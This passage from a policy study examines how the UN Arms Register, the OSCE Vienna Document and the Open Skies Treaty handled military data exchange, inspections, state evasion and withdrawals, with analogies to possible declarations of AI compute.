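Some governments consider the Register discriminatory because it asks importers to disclose more than states with large arms industries. The objection dates from the Register's creation in 1991, when several developing countries strongly resisted a register of trade alone, and the resolution's supporters had to add text about later including holdings and domestic production. To those countries, the failure to include them looks like a broken bargain.

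Weapons that a state builds under foreign licence count as domestic production, so its import reports leave them out. SIPRI ranked India as the developing world's largest importer of major weapons in 1992, but India's import report for that year listed only three combat aircraft, from the United Kingdom. Most of the rest were weapons that India was building under licence. UNIDIR notes that many states are turning to such arrangements, so the unreported amount is probably growing. A compute register based on imports would similarly favour chip-making countries, because it would leave out the chips they make for themselves.

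The Arab League, most of whose members abstained in the 2025 vote on the Register, considers it unfair for a different reason, which is that it leaves out weapons of mass destruction. The objection is partly about Israel, which reports its conventional arms transfers and is widely believed to have nuclear weapons. Wezeman doubted that Saudi Arabia or Syria would report even if the Register covered such weapons, since most League members had sent nothing even for 1992, before the issue became prominent. Egypt's record fits the League's explanation better, since it reported imports and exports for 1992 but had stopped by 1997, when it was still pressing for the Register to cover these weapons.

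In 2023, SIPRI researchers interviewed officials from three South East Asian governments, who shared the complaint about producers but said it did not affect whether their states reported. UNIDIR also doubts that upgrading the request for data on domestic purchases would increase participation much, because many governments lack the staff or procedures to collect data of any kind. So although the complaint about the Register seems justified, it is probably not a major reason that states do not report. Three governments are a small sample, though, and a country that had left in protest might have answered differently.

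### Why the invitation never became a request

Every expert group since 1994 has considered upgrading the request for data on domestic purchases, and none has recommended it. The groups work by consensus, so a few members can stop a change that most would accept. During the first decade, a dispute over weapons of mass destruction blocked nearly everything else. Arab League states, Cuba and Iran insisted on including these weapons, while the United States, Canada and EU members refused, arguing that other forums dealt with them.

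Later groups were no more successful. The 2016 group, whose 15 members included experts from China, Russia and the United States, examined a proposal to request data on domestic purchases on the same basis as transfers. The 2019 group discussed it again but could not agree on any change. In 2022 the experts recommended a reference form for states that choose to provide the data.

Holdings have received even less attention. In 2016 the experts discussed only how to make reporting them easier, for example through an optional form, and acknowledged that some states regard the information as sensitive. A 1993 Australian government paper, which Laurance and colleagues summarise, suggested that most defence departments could share their order of battle, meaning the structure and equipment of their forces, but would refuse to disclose war stocks of items such as missiles. If that is right, states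 would resist a request for all holdings much more in some categories than in others.

Another likely obstacle is that fewer countries might report. A country that trades no major weapons can currently meet the request with a nil report, and 53 per cent of the 113 reports submitted in 2007 were nil. Most of these countries presumably own some armoured vehicles or artillery, which they would have to count and publish if the UN requested holdings. The 2016 group raised a similar concern about adding small arms as a full category.

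In autumn 2025, Russia told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that it was sceptical about widening the Register's scope, according to a United Nations transcript. It complained that others had used the Register for unrelated purposes, such as setting the terms of arms embargoes. The 2016 experts noted only two cases in which the Security Council had used the Register's definitions this way, so the practice does not seem to have been widespread.

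### How useful an incomplete register is

Wezeman concluded in 2003 that the Register had achieved few of its practical goals. The Register's main purpose was to help prevent destabilising build-ups, but import figures alone cannot show a build-up, because new weapons may be replacing old ones. He illustrated this with Greece and Turkey, which reported the largest tank imports in the Register's history over two years in the early 1990s, by comparing those imports with estimates of the two countries' total stocks from *The Military Balance*, an annual survey by the International Institute for Strategic Studies.

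| | Tank imports reported over two years | Stock in 1991 | Stock in 1996 | Change in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 897 | 1,879 | 1,735 | −144 |
| Turkey | 966 | 3,783 | 4,280 | +497 |

Greece's tank fleet was shrinking even though the Register made it look as if the country was arming rapidly. Turkey's fleet grew, but by about half as much as its imports suggested. These gaps are a strong argument for collecting data on holdings, even if every government reports honestly.

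Wezeman also doubted that better data would be enough. In the 1980s Iraq's suppliers and several of its neighbours saw its growing arsenal as a stabilising counterweight to Iran, and Saudi Arabia and Kuwait paid for some of the weapons. A complete register would have recorded the build-up, but the governments best placed to object supported it.

Chalmers and Greene were more hopeful in 1999, because governments were providing more detail each year and exporters' reports were filling many of the gaps that importers left. They seem to disagree with Wezeman mainly about the Register's prospects, since he cites them among the researchers who considered its value limited. The evidence since then favours Wezeman on that question. Chalmers and Greene expected states to start naming the types of weapon they held, but a third of the states that declared holdings for 2018 still did not name the types,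 and far fewer states were declaring holdings at all.

Still, Wezeman judges the transfer data a little harshly. He accepted that the Register had revealed new information, especially about exports from China and Eastern Europe, and that governments find official figures harder to deny than a research institute's estimates. These benefits are modest, but obtaining them takes few resources.

The 2016 expert group argued that an incomplete report builds more confidence than no report. This is reasonable for transfers, where the other state's report may supply what is missing, but less convincing for holdings, where there is no trading partner to do so. If a state declares its tanks and aircraft but leaves the missile column empty, its neighbours cannot tell whether it has no missiles or is hiding them, and cautious military planners will probably assume it is hiding them.

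## The Vienna Document: exchanging military data and checking it by inspection

Under the Vienna Document, OSCE members declare every year what their forces hold, unit by unit, and may send officers to check one another's declarations. Because it covers holdings, it is a closer precedent for declarations of AI compute than the UN Register. It worked for about three decades, until Russia, whose forces many of the other members most wanted to watch, stopped taking part.

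### From Helsinki to the 2011 version

In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, states agreed to give each other 21 days' notice of exercises with more than 25,000 troops, but inviting observers was optional and states had no right to inspect the exercises. In Stockholm in 1986, they lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops, doubled the notice period to 42 days and agreed to accept inspections at short notice. The first Vienna Document, in 1990, added a yearly exchange of data on armed forces.

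Members revised the document in 1992, 1994, 1999 and 2011. The 1992 version set the troop thresholds that still apply and extended the rules to the new states of Central Asia. In 1999 members added a chapter on regional measures because they feared local conflicts. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* (2023), some neighbours have since agreed lower thresholds between themselves.

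After 1999, the members could not agree on changes for over a decade, and the OSCE presented the 2011 version as the end of an 11-year deadlock. In 2010, members had also agreed to allow single amendments at any time and to reissue the whole text every five years.

### What members declare each year

Each member's data are due by 15 December and describe its forces as of 1 January. The file lists army units down to brigade or regiment level, with each unit's peacetime location, number of personnel and major weapons by type. It also covers land-based air units and any plans to introduce new weapon systems. A foreign officer can therefore see that a particular brigade at a particular base has, say, 40 tanks and 60 armoured vehicles. Members separately share their military budgets and their plans for the size, structure and equipment of their forces.

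States disclose far more under the Vienna Document than under the Register, even when they declare their holdings to the Register, because the Register does not cover where the weapons are. A member that misses the Vienna Document's deadline should also explain why and say when its data will arrive, so not responding is at least recognised as a failure.

The rules apply only within a zone that covers Europe, its adjoining seas and airspace, and Central Asia, but stops at the Ural Mountains in Russia. The United States and Canada therefore declare the forces they keep in Europe but not those at home, and Russia need not declare anything it keeps in Siberia. A compute declaration limited to certain territory would have a similar gap, and computing work is much easier to move out of a zone than a tank brigade.

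Russia has also left some forces within the zone out of its data. Rosa-Hernández (2023), in *How Russia's retreat from the Vienna Document information exchange undermines European security*, reports that the United States objected to the omission of Russian forces in Crimea, Abkhazia and South Ossetia. Russia regards Crimea as its own territory and Abkhazia and South Ossetia as independent states, while most governments regard Crimea as part of Ukraine and the other two as parts of Georgia. Neighbouring states had particularly strong reasons to want data on forces in these places.

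### When a state must announce an exercise

An exercise can hide preparations for an attack, so members must announce large ones at least 42 days ahead and invite observers to the largest. They also send each other a calendar by 15 November of the exercises they plan for the following year. The thresholds are:

| Forces taking part | Notify other members | Invite observers |
|---|---|---|
| Troops | 9,000 | 13,000 |
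| Battle tanks | 250 | 300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 500 | 500 |
| Artillery pieces of at least 100 mm | 250 | 250 |
| Troops in an amphibious, helicopter or parachute landing | 3,000 | 3,500 |

Reaching any one number in a column is enough. An exercise with 8,000 troops and 260 tanks, for example, requires notice but no observers.

The thresholds apply mainly to ground forces. A fleet at sea or an air force can exercise in any strength without notice, unless it is supporting troops on the ground. The troop figures also suit the much larger armies European states had in the early 1990s. In 2012 members agreed to encourage each other to announce some exercises below the thresholds, but this is voluntary.

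### Inspections and evaluation visits

Members can send two kinds of team. Inspectors visit an area to see whether a state is holding an exercise there that it should have announced. Evaluators visit a unit to compare it with the state's yearly declaration.

The host state must reply to an inspection request within 24 hours, and a team of up to four inspectors may enter the country 36 hours after the request. The team then has 48 hours to inspect the area by land and air, although the host can keep it away from sensitive sites. No state has to accept more than three inspections a year, however large its territory.

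The quota for evaluation visits depends on how many units a state reports. It must accept one visit a year for every 60 units, with a minimum of one and a maximum of 15. A state with 300 units therefore accepts:

300 ÷ 60 = 5 visits a year

Even if each visit goes to a different unit, foreign officers check fewer than two per cent of that state's units in a year. The visits therefore do little to expose selective reporting, but they may still deter false declarations because the state cannot be sure which units the officers will choose.

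All the other members share these quotas, so a state that accepts three routine inspections in the spring may have no duty to accept another in a crisis that autumn.

### Questioning unusual activity

Chapter III of the document sets out what a member can do when troop movements worry it. The steps are:

1. It asks the other state for an explanation, which is due within 48 hours.
2. If the answer does not satisfy it, it can ask for a meeting with that state, which other interested members may attend.
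3. Either state can then request a meeting of all members, which may recommend ways to reduce the tension.

None of these steps carries a penalty, and they mainly put questions and answers on the record. The OSCE's summary of one full meeting, the *84th Special Joint Meeting of the Forum for Security Co-operation*, lists statements by Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia, Ukraine, the United States and several others.

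A state can also use Chapter III to dispel concerns about its own military activity by inviting visitors. Ukraine did this in 2014, after Russia's first invasion, when it requested a visit by unarmed military and civilian personnel, starting in Odesa. The visitors could not enter Crimea, according to Rosa Hernández's *Russia Refuses Annual Vienna Document Data Exchange* (2023).

The ordinary inspection rules also remained in use that year. By October 2014, 27 states had taken part in 19 verification visits in Ukraine, and 11 states, including Ukraine, had taken part in five visits in Russia, according to the online encyclopedia article *Vienna Document*. Inspectors could not visit the parts of Ukraine that its government did not control. Members could therefore check Ukrainian forces fairly thoroughly, but not the areas where Russia and its allies were active.

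### Complying on paper

Members can follow these rules closely and still reveal little about their exercises. One way is to hold a snap exercise, which a government begins without warning its own troops. Instead of giving 42 days' notice, the state only has to notify the other members when the exercise starts. It does not have to invite observers unless the exercise lasts more than 72 hours.

Russia has used this exemption often and says that announcing a test of readiness in advance would defeat its purpose. That is a fair point, and presumably why members agreed to the exemption. But the exemption also allows what neighbours fear most, a large, sudden movement of troops. On 26 February 2014, as its forces were taking control of Crimea, Russia began a snap exercise with what it said were 150,000 troops.

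A state can also avoid giving notice by splitting an exercise, because the duty to notify applies to a single activity under a single operational command. An army that wants to train 30,000 troops at once can run four exercises of 7,500 under separate commands, each below the 9,000-troop threshold. Rosa-Hernández writes that NATO members accused Russia of routinely dividing large manoeuvres into a mix of regular and snap exercises that each stayed under 13,000 troops.

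Russia, for its part, objected to NATO exercises near its borders, and to Sweden and Finland taking part in some of them before they joined the alliance. In March 2023 its chief delegate to the Vienna military talks, Konstantin Gavrilov, said Russia had learned from the press, not through the document's channels, that a large multinational exercise called Orion-23 had started in France. Russia had itself stopped sharing data by then, which weakened his complaint.

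### Zapad-2017

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns Zapad-2017, an exercise that Russia and Belarus held in September 2017. The two governments declared 12,700 troops, about 7,200 of them Belarusian and 5,500 Russian. They had to announce an exercise of that size, but would have had to invite observers only if it had involved at least 300 more troops.

Western governments did not believe the figure. Shortly before the exercise began, Germany's defence minister, Ursula von der Leyen, said that more than 100,000 troops would take part, about eight times the declared number. Most later Western estimates were lower but still in the tens of thousands. Russia maintained that its declaration was correct and that the exercise was defensive. Belarus voluntarily invited observers from several neighbouring countries.

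The gap is too wide to be a counting error, but it does not show that the declaration was false. The high estimates included other drills that Russian forces were holding at around the same time, some far from Belarus. Russia counted only the troops it considered part of the exercise, and it could defend this because the rule applies to a single command. An inspector in Belarus might have found exactly the declared number of troops there and learned nothing about the troops elsewhere.

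A similar discrepancy later appeared in the official figures for Zapad-2021. Russia announced that up to 200,000 troops would take part, while Belarus declared 12,800 on its own territory, again just below the observation threshold. Russia used the larger figure to impress audiences at home and abroad, but other states' right to observe the exercise depended on the smaller one.

Some Western officials had feared that Zapad-2017 was cover for an attack, but no attack followed. A suspiciously low declaration is therefore weak evidence of hostile plans, though it is much better evidence that a state wants to avoid observers, which it may have many reasons to do. Any compute register that required detail only above a certain size would give governments a similar reason to build data centres just below that size, or to declare one large site as several small ones.

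### Why members never closed the gaps

The document's weaknesses were well known, and both Russia and NATO members proposed changes, but never at the same time. Before 2014, Russia repeatedly asked to modernise the document. The Arms Control Association reports that the United States and its allies showed no interest, mainly because Russia had suspended its participation in the Conventional Armed Forces in Europe treaty in 2007. That treaty set legally binding limits on heavy weapons. Russia left it in November 2023, and the NATO parties then suspended it.

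The positions reversed after Russia seized Crimea. NATO members now wanted changes, while Russia withdrew its own proposals and said that NATO would first have to end its "containment" policy. The participating states were due to update the text in 2016 but could not agree. Germany and 33 co-sponsors, including every NATO member, Sweden, Finland, Georgia and Ukraine, tried again in 2019 with a package of reforms that Russia rejected outright, according to the German Federal Foreign Office.

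Amending the document requires consensus, so a state that benefits from a gap in the rules can keep it open, and after 2014 Russia had little reason to give up its snap exercises. Western governments had missed an earlier opportunity, when Russia was at least willing to negotiate. They may have been right that its proposals were not worth much, but they never tested this.

### The breakdown, 2021–23

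In spring 2021 Russian forces massed near Ukraine. Ukraine used the Chapter III procedure to ask for an explanation, and Russia refused, saying it had no obligation to give one. Russia did accept a Swiss inspection in the Voronezh and Belgorod regions, both near Ukraine. It did not invade that spring.

Several states tried the procedure again in December 2021, during a second build-up. In January 2022 Russia and Belarus announced a joint exercise called Allied Resolve. Latvia asked to carry out an inspection in Russia on 2 February to check whether Russia was holding exercises it should have announced. Russia refused, citing the pandemic. Latvia's defence ministry pointed out that the pandemic had not stopped Russia from moving very large numbers of troops.

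Russia then suspended all inspections and evaluation visits on its territory, citing the pandemic. The reason was plausible on its face, and therefore convenient, because many other states had also stopped hosting visits at some point since 2020.

Lithuania meanwhile asked Belarus to explain Allied Resolve. Rosa Hernández describes the exchange in a chapter of Friesendorf and Kartsonaki's *OSCE Insights 2023* (2024). Belarus replied that it did not have to give advance notice because this was a snap exercise, and that the forces involved were below the thresholds anyway. Neither claim was very convincing, since Belarus and Russia had announced the exercise weeks earlier and Belarus had said publicly that nearly all of its armed forces would take part.

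Lithuania asked for a meeting, which took place on 14 February. Belarus gave no clear answers and Russia did not attend. On 18 February Ukraine called for a joint session of all members, and Russia stayed away again. It invaded Ukraine six days later, partly from Belarus, with troops it had sent there for Allied Resolve.

The German Federal Foreign Office dates Russia's permanent retreat from the document to March 2022. The yearly exchange of data lasted a little longer. In July Czechia suspended its commitments under the document towards Russia, but not towards the other members. In August Russia's defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, said that the document remained formally in force but had no prospect of being implemented in practice. In November Ukraine announced that it would not take part in the data exchange for 2023, due the following month.

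Russia told the other members by letter on 16 January 2023 that it would not provide its data either. European Pravda's *Russia refuses to disclose information about its armed forces to OSCE* (2023) gives this date. Some accounts say January 2022, but the letter mentions the Czech and Ukrainian decisions, which came later that year.

### Russia's reasons

In the letter, Gavrilov gave the Czech and Ukrainian decisions as the reason for Russia's own. He also assumed that any data Russia shared would "for sure end up in the hands of" both countries. In March, Foreign Ministry official Nikolay Kobrinets told the Russian state news agency TASS that Western countries were using the document to gather intelligence for Ukraine's armed forces.

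Russia's letter also listed smaller complaints: that 29 members had sent certain notifications late, that the Netherlands had dropped Russia from its mailing list, and that Bulgaria, France and Poland had failed to invite Russian representatives to their bases. These complaints may be accurate, but they do not explain the decision well, because Russia had itself stopped hosting visits six months before Czechia acted.

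The fear that Ukraine would see the data is more credible. A list of units with their locations and weapons would help an enemy in wartime, and after a year of heavy losses an accurate return might also have revealed weakness. Ukraine had the same reason to withhold its own data, and a stronger justification, since Russia had invaded it. The exchange suited states that were suspicious of each other but not at war. A government that declared the locations of its data centres might face the same problem, because an enemy could use the list to choose targets.

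Kobrinets also said that Russia had never applied its OSCE commitments selectively, which is hard to accept because it had not declared its forces in Crimea, Abkhazia and South Ossetia. He said Russia was not renouncing its obligations and that its next steps would depend on how other members behaved, which leaves it room to return without admitting that it left.

### Who still takes part

Other members kept providing data after Russia refused. By February 2023, according to an anonymous official quoted by Rosa Hernández, 50 of the 57 members had provided their data for the year on time and four had provided them late. The four were Armenia, Mongolia, Poland and, despite its announcement in November, Ukraine. Only Russia, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan had sent nothing, and the last two had sent no data for years.

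| Data for 2023, as of February 2023 | Members |
|---|---|
| Provided on time | 50 |
| Provided late | 4 |
| Not provided | 3 |

That is a participation rate of 95 per cent, compared with the 39 per cent of UN members that reported to the Register in 2025. The comparison somewhat favours the Vienna Document, because many of its members are NATO allies or close partners with little to hide from each other, and a few are so small that they have almost nothing to declare.

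The United States said in February 2023 that it was still providing information to every member, including Russia. Western governments could have stopped sending Russia their data, but that would have achieved little unless they had also cut off Belarus. Rosa-Hernández pointed out that Belarus, Russia's ally, could pass the data on.

Belarus has stayed in the regime in a limited way. In June 2022 it said it was ready to resume verification visits, although NATO members then suspended much of their cooperation with it. In September 2023 it briefed the other members on an exercise with Russia and other allies, and it joined a visit to an air base in Kazakhstan. In September 2025 it invited foreign observers, including American officers, to the latest Zapad exercise.

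In December 2025 the German Federal Foreign Office reported that members were still carrying out many inspections, visits and other measures, some under bilateral agreements. It said Armenia and Azerbaijan were implementing the document only to a limited extent because of recent conflicts. Germany strongly supports the document and gives no figures, so its assessment may be somewhat generous. The US State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), a yearly review of how other countries keep their commitments, has Vienna Document entries on Armenia, Kyrgyzstan, Russia and Uzbekistan.

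The regime therefore still works across most of Europe, but mainly among states that don't expect to fight each other. SIPRI (2026) finds that states are increasingly unwilling to accept transparency measures because they believe these could give adversaries an advantage.

### Did refusals give useful warning?

Before the 2022 invasion, Russia refused to answer questions, refused an inspection and stayed away from meetings. This does not show by itself that refusal is a reliable sign of an attack. Spring 2021 is a useful comparison, because Russia also massed troops then but did not invade.

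| | Spring 2021 | Early 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Request for an explanation | Russia refused to answer | Russia did not attend the meetings; Belarus answered evasively |
| Request for an inspection | Russia accepted a Swiss team | Russia refused a Latvian team, then suspended all visits |
| What followed | No invasion | Invasion on 24 February |

Russia refused to explain itself both times, so that refusal was not a reliable warning of invasion. Its refusal to admit inspectors looks more informative, because it happened only before the invasion. But there is only one case with an invasion and one without, and the pandemic gave Russia an excuse for refusing inspectors that other governments could not entirely dismiss.

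A refusal to allow an inspection is useful as a warning only if it is more likely before an attack than at other times. Suppose officials put the chance of an attack at 20 per cent, and believe that a state planning one is twice as likely to refuse an inspection as a state that is not. A refusal would then double the odds of an attack from 1:4 to 2:4, raising the chance to about 33 per cent. That would justify closer attention and perhaps some precautions, but few governments would mobilise an army in response.

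In early 2022 governments also had better evidence. Satellite images showed the troops near Ukraine, and the United States had been warning publicly of an invasion for months, so well-informed governments probably learned little from the Vienna Document. In *OSCE Insights 2023* Rosa Hernández rates it more highly, arguing that it "sounded the alarm" about Russia's manoeuvres and helped to prevent deception. It does seem to have helped prevent deception, because Russia and Belarus could not present the build-up as routine without facing formal questions, and their evasions made their public denials less believable.

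Missing data were less informative than refused inspections. Russia stopped providing its yearly data almost a year after its invasion of Ukraine began, too late to serve as a warning. Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan had sent nothing for so long that their neighbours learned nothing new from another missed deadline. Other governments can learn from a gap in the data mainly when a state that has reported regularly suddenly stops, and even then they need to know whether there is an innocent explanation.

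Refusals to answer were probably most useful to the smaller states. Latvia and Lithuania lack the satellites and intelligence services of the United States, but under the document they could put formal questions to Russia and Belarus. They could then cite the refusals in public without having to reveal intelligence or persuade anyone to trust it.

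## The Open Skies Treaty: mutual overflights and the two withdrawals

The Open Skies Treaty does not require states to declare their forces, so a state cannot leave a tank brigade off a list, as it can under the Vienna Document. States can still dispute where, when and how far a visiting aircraft may fly. The United States and Russia did so for years and then left the treaty 13 months apart.

Dwight Eisenhower first proposed mutual overflights to the Soviet Union in 1955, and Moscow refused. George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989, this time for all members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact. According to Masters, in *Open Skies*, Bush expected mutual overflights to favour the United States, which was already so open that the Soviets would gain little from flying over it. Russia, Belarus and Ukraine did not ratify the treaty until 2000–01, so it took effect almost ten years after signing. In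 the meantime, members flew nearly 400 test missions, according to *Open Skies*, a 2004 study for UNIDIR by Dunay, Krasznai and colleagues.

### One flight, step by step

The text of the treaty sets out the procedure in detail:

1. At least 72 hours before its team arrives, the observing state tells the host when the team is coming and in which aircraft. It tells all the other members at the same time. The host must reply within 24 hours and may insist on supplying the aircraft itself.
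2. When the aircraft lands, host officials check that the covers over its cameras are still in place, which shows that the crew took no photographs on the way. They may then inspect the aircraft and its sensors. If the host supplies the aircraft, the visitors may inspect the sensors instead.
3. The visitors hand over a plan with the exact route. The host has four hours to accept it or propose changes. If the two sides still disagree eight hours after the visitors submitted the plan, the visitors may cancel without using up one of their flights for the year.
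4. The flight starts at least 24 hours after the visitors submit the plan. The aircraft flies directly from point to point and may not circle over anything. At least two monitors from the host state are on board, with an interpreter.
5. The images stay on the aircraft until it lands, since the treaty bans sending them out during the flight. Both sides watch as the crew seals the film or tapes. The host receives a copy, and any other member may order one.
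6. Within seven days of leaving, the observing state sends all members a report on the flight.

The route may cover any point in the host country, including airspace that the host has declared hazardous. The host may propose changes because of bad weather, a closed airfield or a plan that breaks the treaty's rules, but its changes may not prevent the visitors from observing any point.

The host country knows at least four days ahead that a flight is coming, but it learns the route only about a day before take-off. That is enough time to move some tanks indoors, but not to hide an airfield.

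The treaty also limits the sensors' resolution, which it defines as the smallest gap at which two neighbouring objects still appear separate. Resolution may be no finer than 30 centimetres for cameras, 50 centimetres for infrared scanners and three metres for radar. Dunay and colleagues explain that the negotiators wanted analysts to be able to identify major weapons reliably but not study them in detail. The sensors must be of a kind that every member can buy, and the aircraft may not carry equipment for intercepting signals.

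*The Spanish Verification Unit Participates in an ‘Open Skies’ Observation Flight* (2025), an account by Spain's defence staff (EMAD), describes one such flight over Bosnia and Herzegovina in July 2025. Portugal led the team, which also included Spain, Romania and the Benelux countries and flew in a Romanian An-30 aircraft. Bosnian officials inspected the aircraft and its sensors in Sarajevo before take-off. The team then flew 711.5 kilometres in a single leg and took 600 images, mainly of military installations. Technicians processed the images in Sarajevo, and every country taking part received a copy.

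### Quotas and who used them

Each member has a passive quota, the number of flights it must accept in a year. It may make no more flights than it has to accept, so a state cannot fly over others often while accepting few flights itself. The United States had a quota of 42, and Russia and Belarus shared another 42 as a single group. Germany, France, the United Kingdom, Italy, Canada, Turkey and Ukraine each had 12, and Portugal had two.

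A further rule stops one state from using up another's quota. A member may fly over any one country no more often than half its own total or half the host's total, whichever is smaller. For Canada and the Russian-Belarusian group the two figures are:

12 ÷ 2 = 6 and 42 ÷ 2 = 21

Canada could make at most six flights a year over Russia and Belarus. Every autumn the treaty's members also had to decide by consensus who would fly over whom the following year.

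Kertysova and Graef (2021), in *Open Skies in the Arctic*, compared the Arctic states' quotas with the flights that took place. Their maximum covers only 13 of the 14 years, presumably because there were no regular flights in 2018.

| Member | Yearly quota | Maximum flights, 2006–19 | Actual flights | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia and Belarus | 42 | 546 | 465 | 85% |
| United States | 42 | 546 | 77 | 14% |
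| Canada | 12 | 156 | 15 | 10% |
| Sweden | 7 | 91 | 22 | 24% |
| Norway | 7 | 91 | 20 | 22% |
| Denmark | 6 | 78 | 21 | 27% |
| Finland | 5 | 65 | 17 | 26% |
| Iceland | 4 | 52 | 0 | 0% |

The quotas were equal, but most members wanted to observe Russia, which was by far the most closely watched member. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2020), the United States flew over Russia nearly three times as often as Russia flew over the United States. NATO members had agreed not to fly over each other, so Russia and Belarus made all 77 flights over the United States.

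The treaty offered states without satellites images they could not easily get on their own. A small country did not need its own aircraft, because it could join another member's flight or lease a plane. Sweden often leased its Saab 340 to Norway, Denmark and Finland. Members could also buy images from each other's flights for the cost of copying them. Dunay and colleagues contrast this with spy satellites, whose owners decide what to share and with whom.

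Members could also invite extra flights in a crisis. Ukraine did this in 2014, and the flights helped monitor activity along its border with Russia.

### Disputes about access

Russia and the United States each accused the other of restricting access, and in most of these disputes the treaty's wording gave each side some support. Davis gives the fullest account in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*, a chapter in SIPRI's yearbook.

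In 2014 Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed region between Poland and Lithuania, to a total length of 500 kilometres. It said that a Polish flight earlier that year had endangered civil aviation. Other members objected that the limit broke the treaty and reduced coverage of an important military area. They seem to have had the better case, because the treaty sets maximum distances by airfield and has no separate figure for Kaliningrad. A short route could still pass over any given base, but covering the whole region would take more flights, and each flight counted against a quota.

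From 2010, Russia banned flights within 10 kilometres of its border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia. The treaty requires aircraft to stay that far from the border of any neighbouring state that is not a member, and Russia applied this rule because it recognises the two regions as independent. The United States and other members regard the regions as part of Georgia, which is a member, so they thought the rule did not apply.

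This dispute was probably more about recognition than about what visiting crews could see. The treaty allows cameras that cover the ground up to 50 kilometres on either side of the aircraft, so a crew that stayed outside the strip could still photograph much of it at an angle. But a government that followed Russia's flight path might have appeared to accept the border as an international one.

Georgia responded in 2012 by banning all Russian observation flights over its territory. In 2018 Russia offered to open the corridor if Georgia let Russian aircraft in again, but the two countries had not agreed by the end of 2020. Their dispute also kept the treaty's members from reaching the consensus needed to distribute flights for 2018, so no regular flights took place that year.

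In 2019, Russia refused to let a Canadian and American team fly over a military exercise. The United States called this a violation. Russia said it was concerned about flight safety and had offered another time, which the Americans rejected.

The treaty lets a host propose a different time for a flight through hazardous airspace. It guarantees access to every place but does not clearly guarantee access at a particular time, and a flight can observe an exercise only while it is under way. Russia may therefore have stayed within the wording while defeating the purpose of the flight. Inspectors of AI compute would face the same problem. Operators can switch chips between tasks within hours, so a visit at a time the host chose would reveal little about what the chips normally do.

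In 2017 the United States limited the length of Russian flights over Hawaii, home of the US Pacific Fleet, and stopped offering Russian crews overnight accommodation at two air force bases. Russia responded by reducing the number of airfields that American crews could use. *US formally withdraws from Open Skies treaty* (Jennings) also reports that Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, complained about limits on flights over the Aleutian Islands and on the altitude of Russian aircraft.

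The American measures were meant to pressure Russia to lift its own restrictions, but there is little sign that they worked. In February 2020 Russia did allow Estonia, Lithuania and the United States to make a 505-kilometre flight over Kaliningrad. By then Washington had been threatening to leave the treaty for months, and Davis suggests that Russia may have been trying to influence the debate about an American withdrawal.

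It is hard to say how serious the Russian violations were. In its yearly compliance reports from 2005 to 2017, the US State Department expressed serious concerns but did not formally find Russia in violation. It did so in the 2018 report, although Russia's limits on flights over Kaliningrad and along the Georgian border were already several years old. Davis points out that this was the first report drafted entirely under Donald Trump. The new finding therefore seems to owe more to the change of government in Washington than to new Russian conduct.

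### The United States leaves

On 21 May 2020 the State Department announced that the United States would withdraw. It gave formal notice the next day, which started the six-month waiting period. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said that the United States might reconsider if Russia returned to full compliance. Masters reports that the administration also accused Russia of using its flights to identify potential targets in the United States.

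Other members shared the complaints about Russia but disagreed with withdrawal as the remedy. Twelve European governments, ten of them in NATO, said they were concerned about how Russia was applying the treaty but would continue to take part. The European Union's foreign policy chief, Josep Borrell, argued that leaving a treaty does not resolve another member's non-compliance. No other member suggested that Russia's conduct was bad enough to endanger the treaty.

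The treaty requires a conference whenever a member gives notice of withdrawal. On 6 July 2020, 188 representatives from all 34 members met by video, according to the OSCE's *Conference of States Parties to the Open Skies Treaty discusses U.S. intent* (2020). They discussed quotas and finances but could not stop the U.S. withdrawal.

By giving notice in May, the Trump administration made sure that the United States would be out of the treaty before a new president could take office. A US law required the administration to tell Congress 120 days before giving notice, but it did not. When Trump signed that law, he argued that such provisions raised constitutional concerns.

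*U.S. Completes Open Skies Treaty Withdrawal* (Reif and Bugos, 2020) describes a proposal by Peter Jones, who had helped negotiate the treaty for Canada, to keep the US withdrawal from taking effect. The remaining members would pause the treaty at one minute to midnight on 21 November, and Joe Biden could cancel the withdrawal after becoming president. Diplomats in Vienna reportedly discussed the idea but did not adopt it, and the United States left on 22 November.

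### Why one exit changed the bargain

While the United States and Russia were both members, each could fly over the other and order copies of images from any member's flights. The American withdrawal ended this for both countries, though each kept some indirect access.

| | Before the US exit | After the US exit |
|---|---|---|
| Russian flights over the United States | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Russian flights over US bases in Europe | Allowed | Allowed, if the host countries keep to the treaty |
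| US flights over Russia | Allowed | Not allowed |
| US access to allies' images of Russia | A right under the treaty | Only if an ally passes them on |

Davis reports that shortly before the American announcement, a group of 16 retired European commanders and defence ministers warned that leaving would favour Russia. Russia could still observe American forces in Europe, while the United States could no longer fly over Russia. In October 2020 members agreed on flights for 2021, and Russia shifted to Europe the flights it would have made over the United States.

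The Russian government thought the imbalance worked against Russia. It would still have to accept flights by America's allies, who might share the pictures with Washington, but could no longer fly over the United States. On 12 November, ten days before the withdrawal took effect, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov set two conditions for staying. The remaining members would have to confirm in writing that they would keep all of their territory open to flights, including areas with US bases. They would also have to commit to not giving the United States data from flights over Russia.

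The first condition added little to the treaty, which already required members to accept flights over their whole territory, with no exception for foreign bases. The second was harder to meet. The treaty's article on images gives members a right to copies and limits their use to the treaty's purposes, but it does not explicitly forbid members from giving them to a state that has left. Most of the members flying over Russia were close military allies of the United States and routinely shared intelligence with it.

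A written promise would not have solved this problem, because Russia could not check whether an ally was keeping it. The observed state cannot detect when someone copies an image. If governments exchanged figures on AI compute in confidence, a member's withdrawal could cause the same dispute, particularly if that state remained allied with some of the remaining members.

### Russia's ultimatum and exit

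Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies* reports that on 11 December 2020 Russia proposed new rules on data security to the Open Skies Consultative Commission, the members' decision-making body in Vienna. The commission was due to discuss them on 25 January. But on 22 December Russia bypassed the commission and told the other members in a diplomatic note that it would begin to withdraw unless they accepted the proposal in a legally binding form before 1 January.

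Sixteen European states rejected the ultimatum on 30 December but said they were still willing to discuss the matter in the commission. On 15 January 2021 Russia announced that it was starting its domestic withdrawal procedures.

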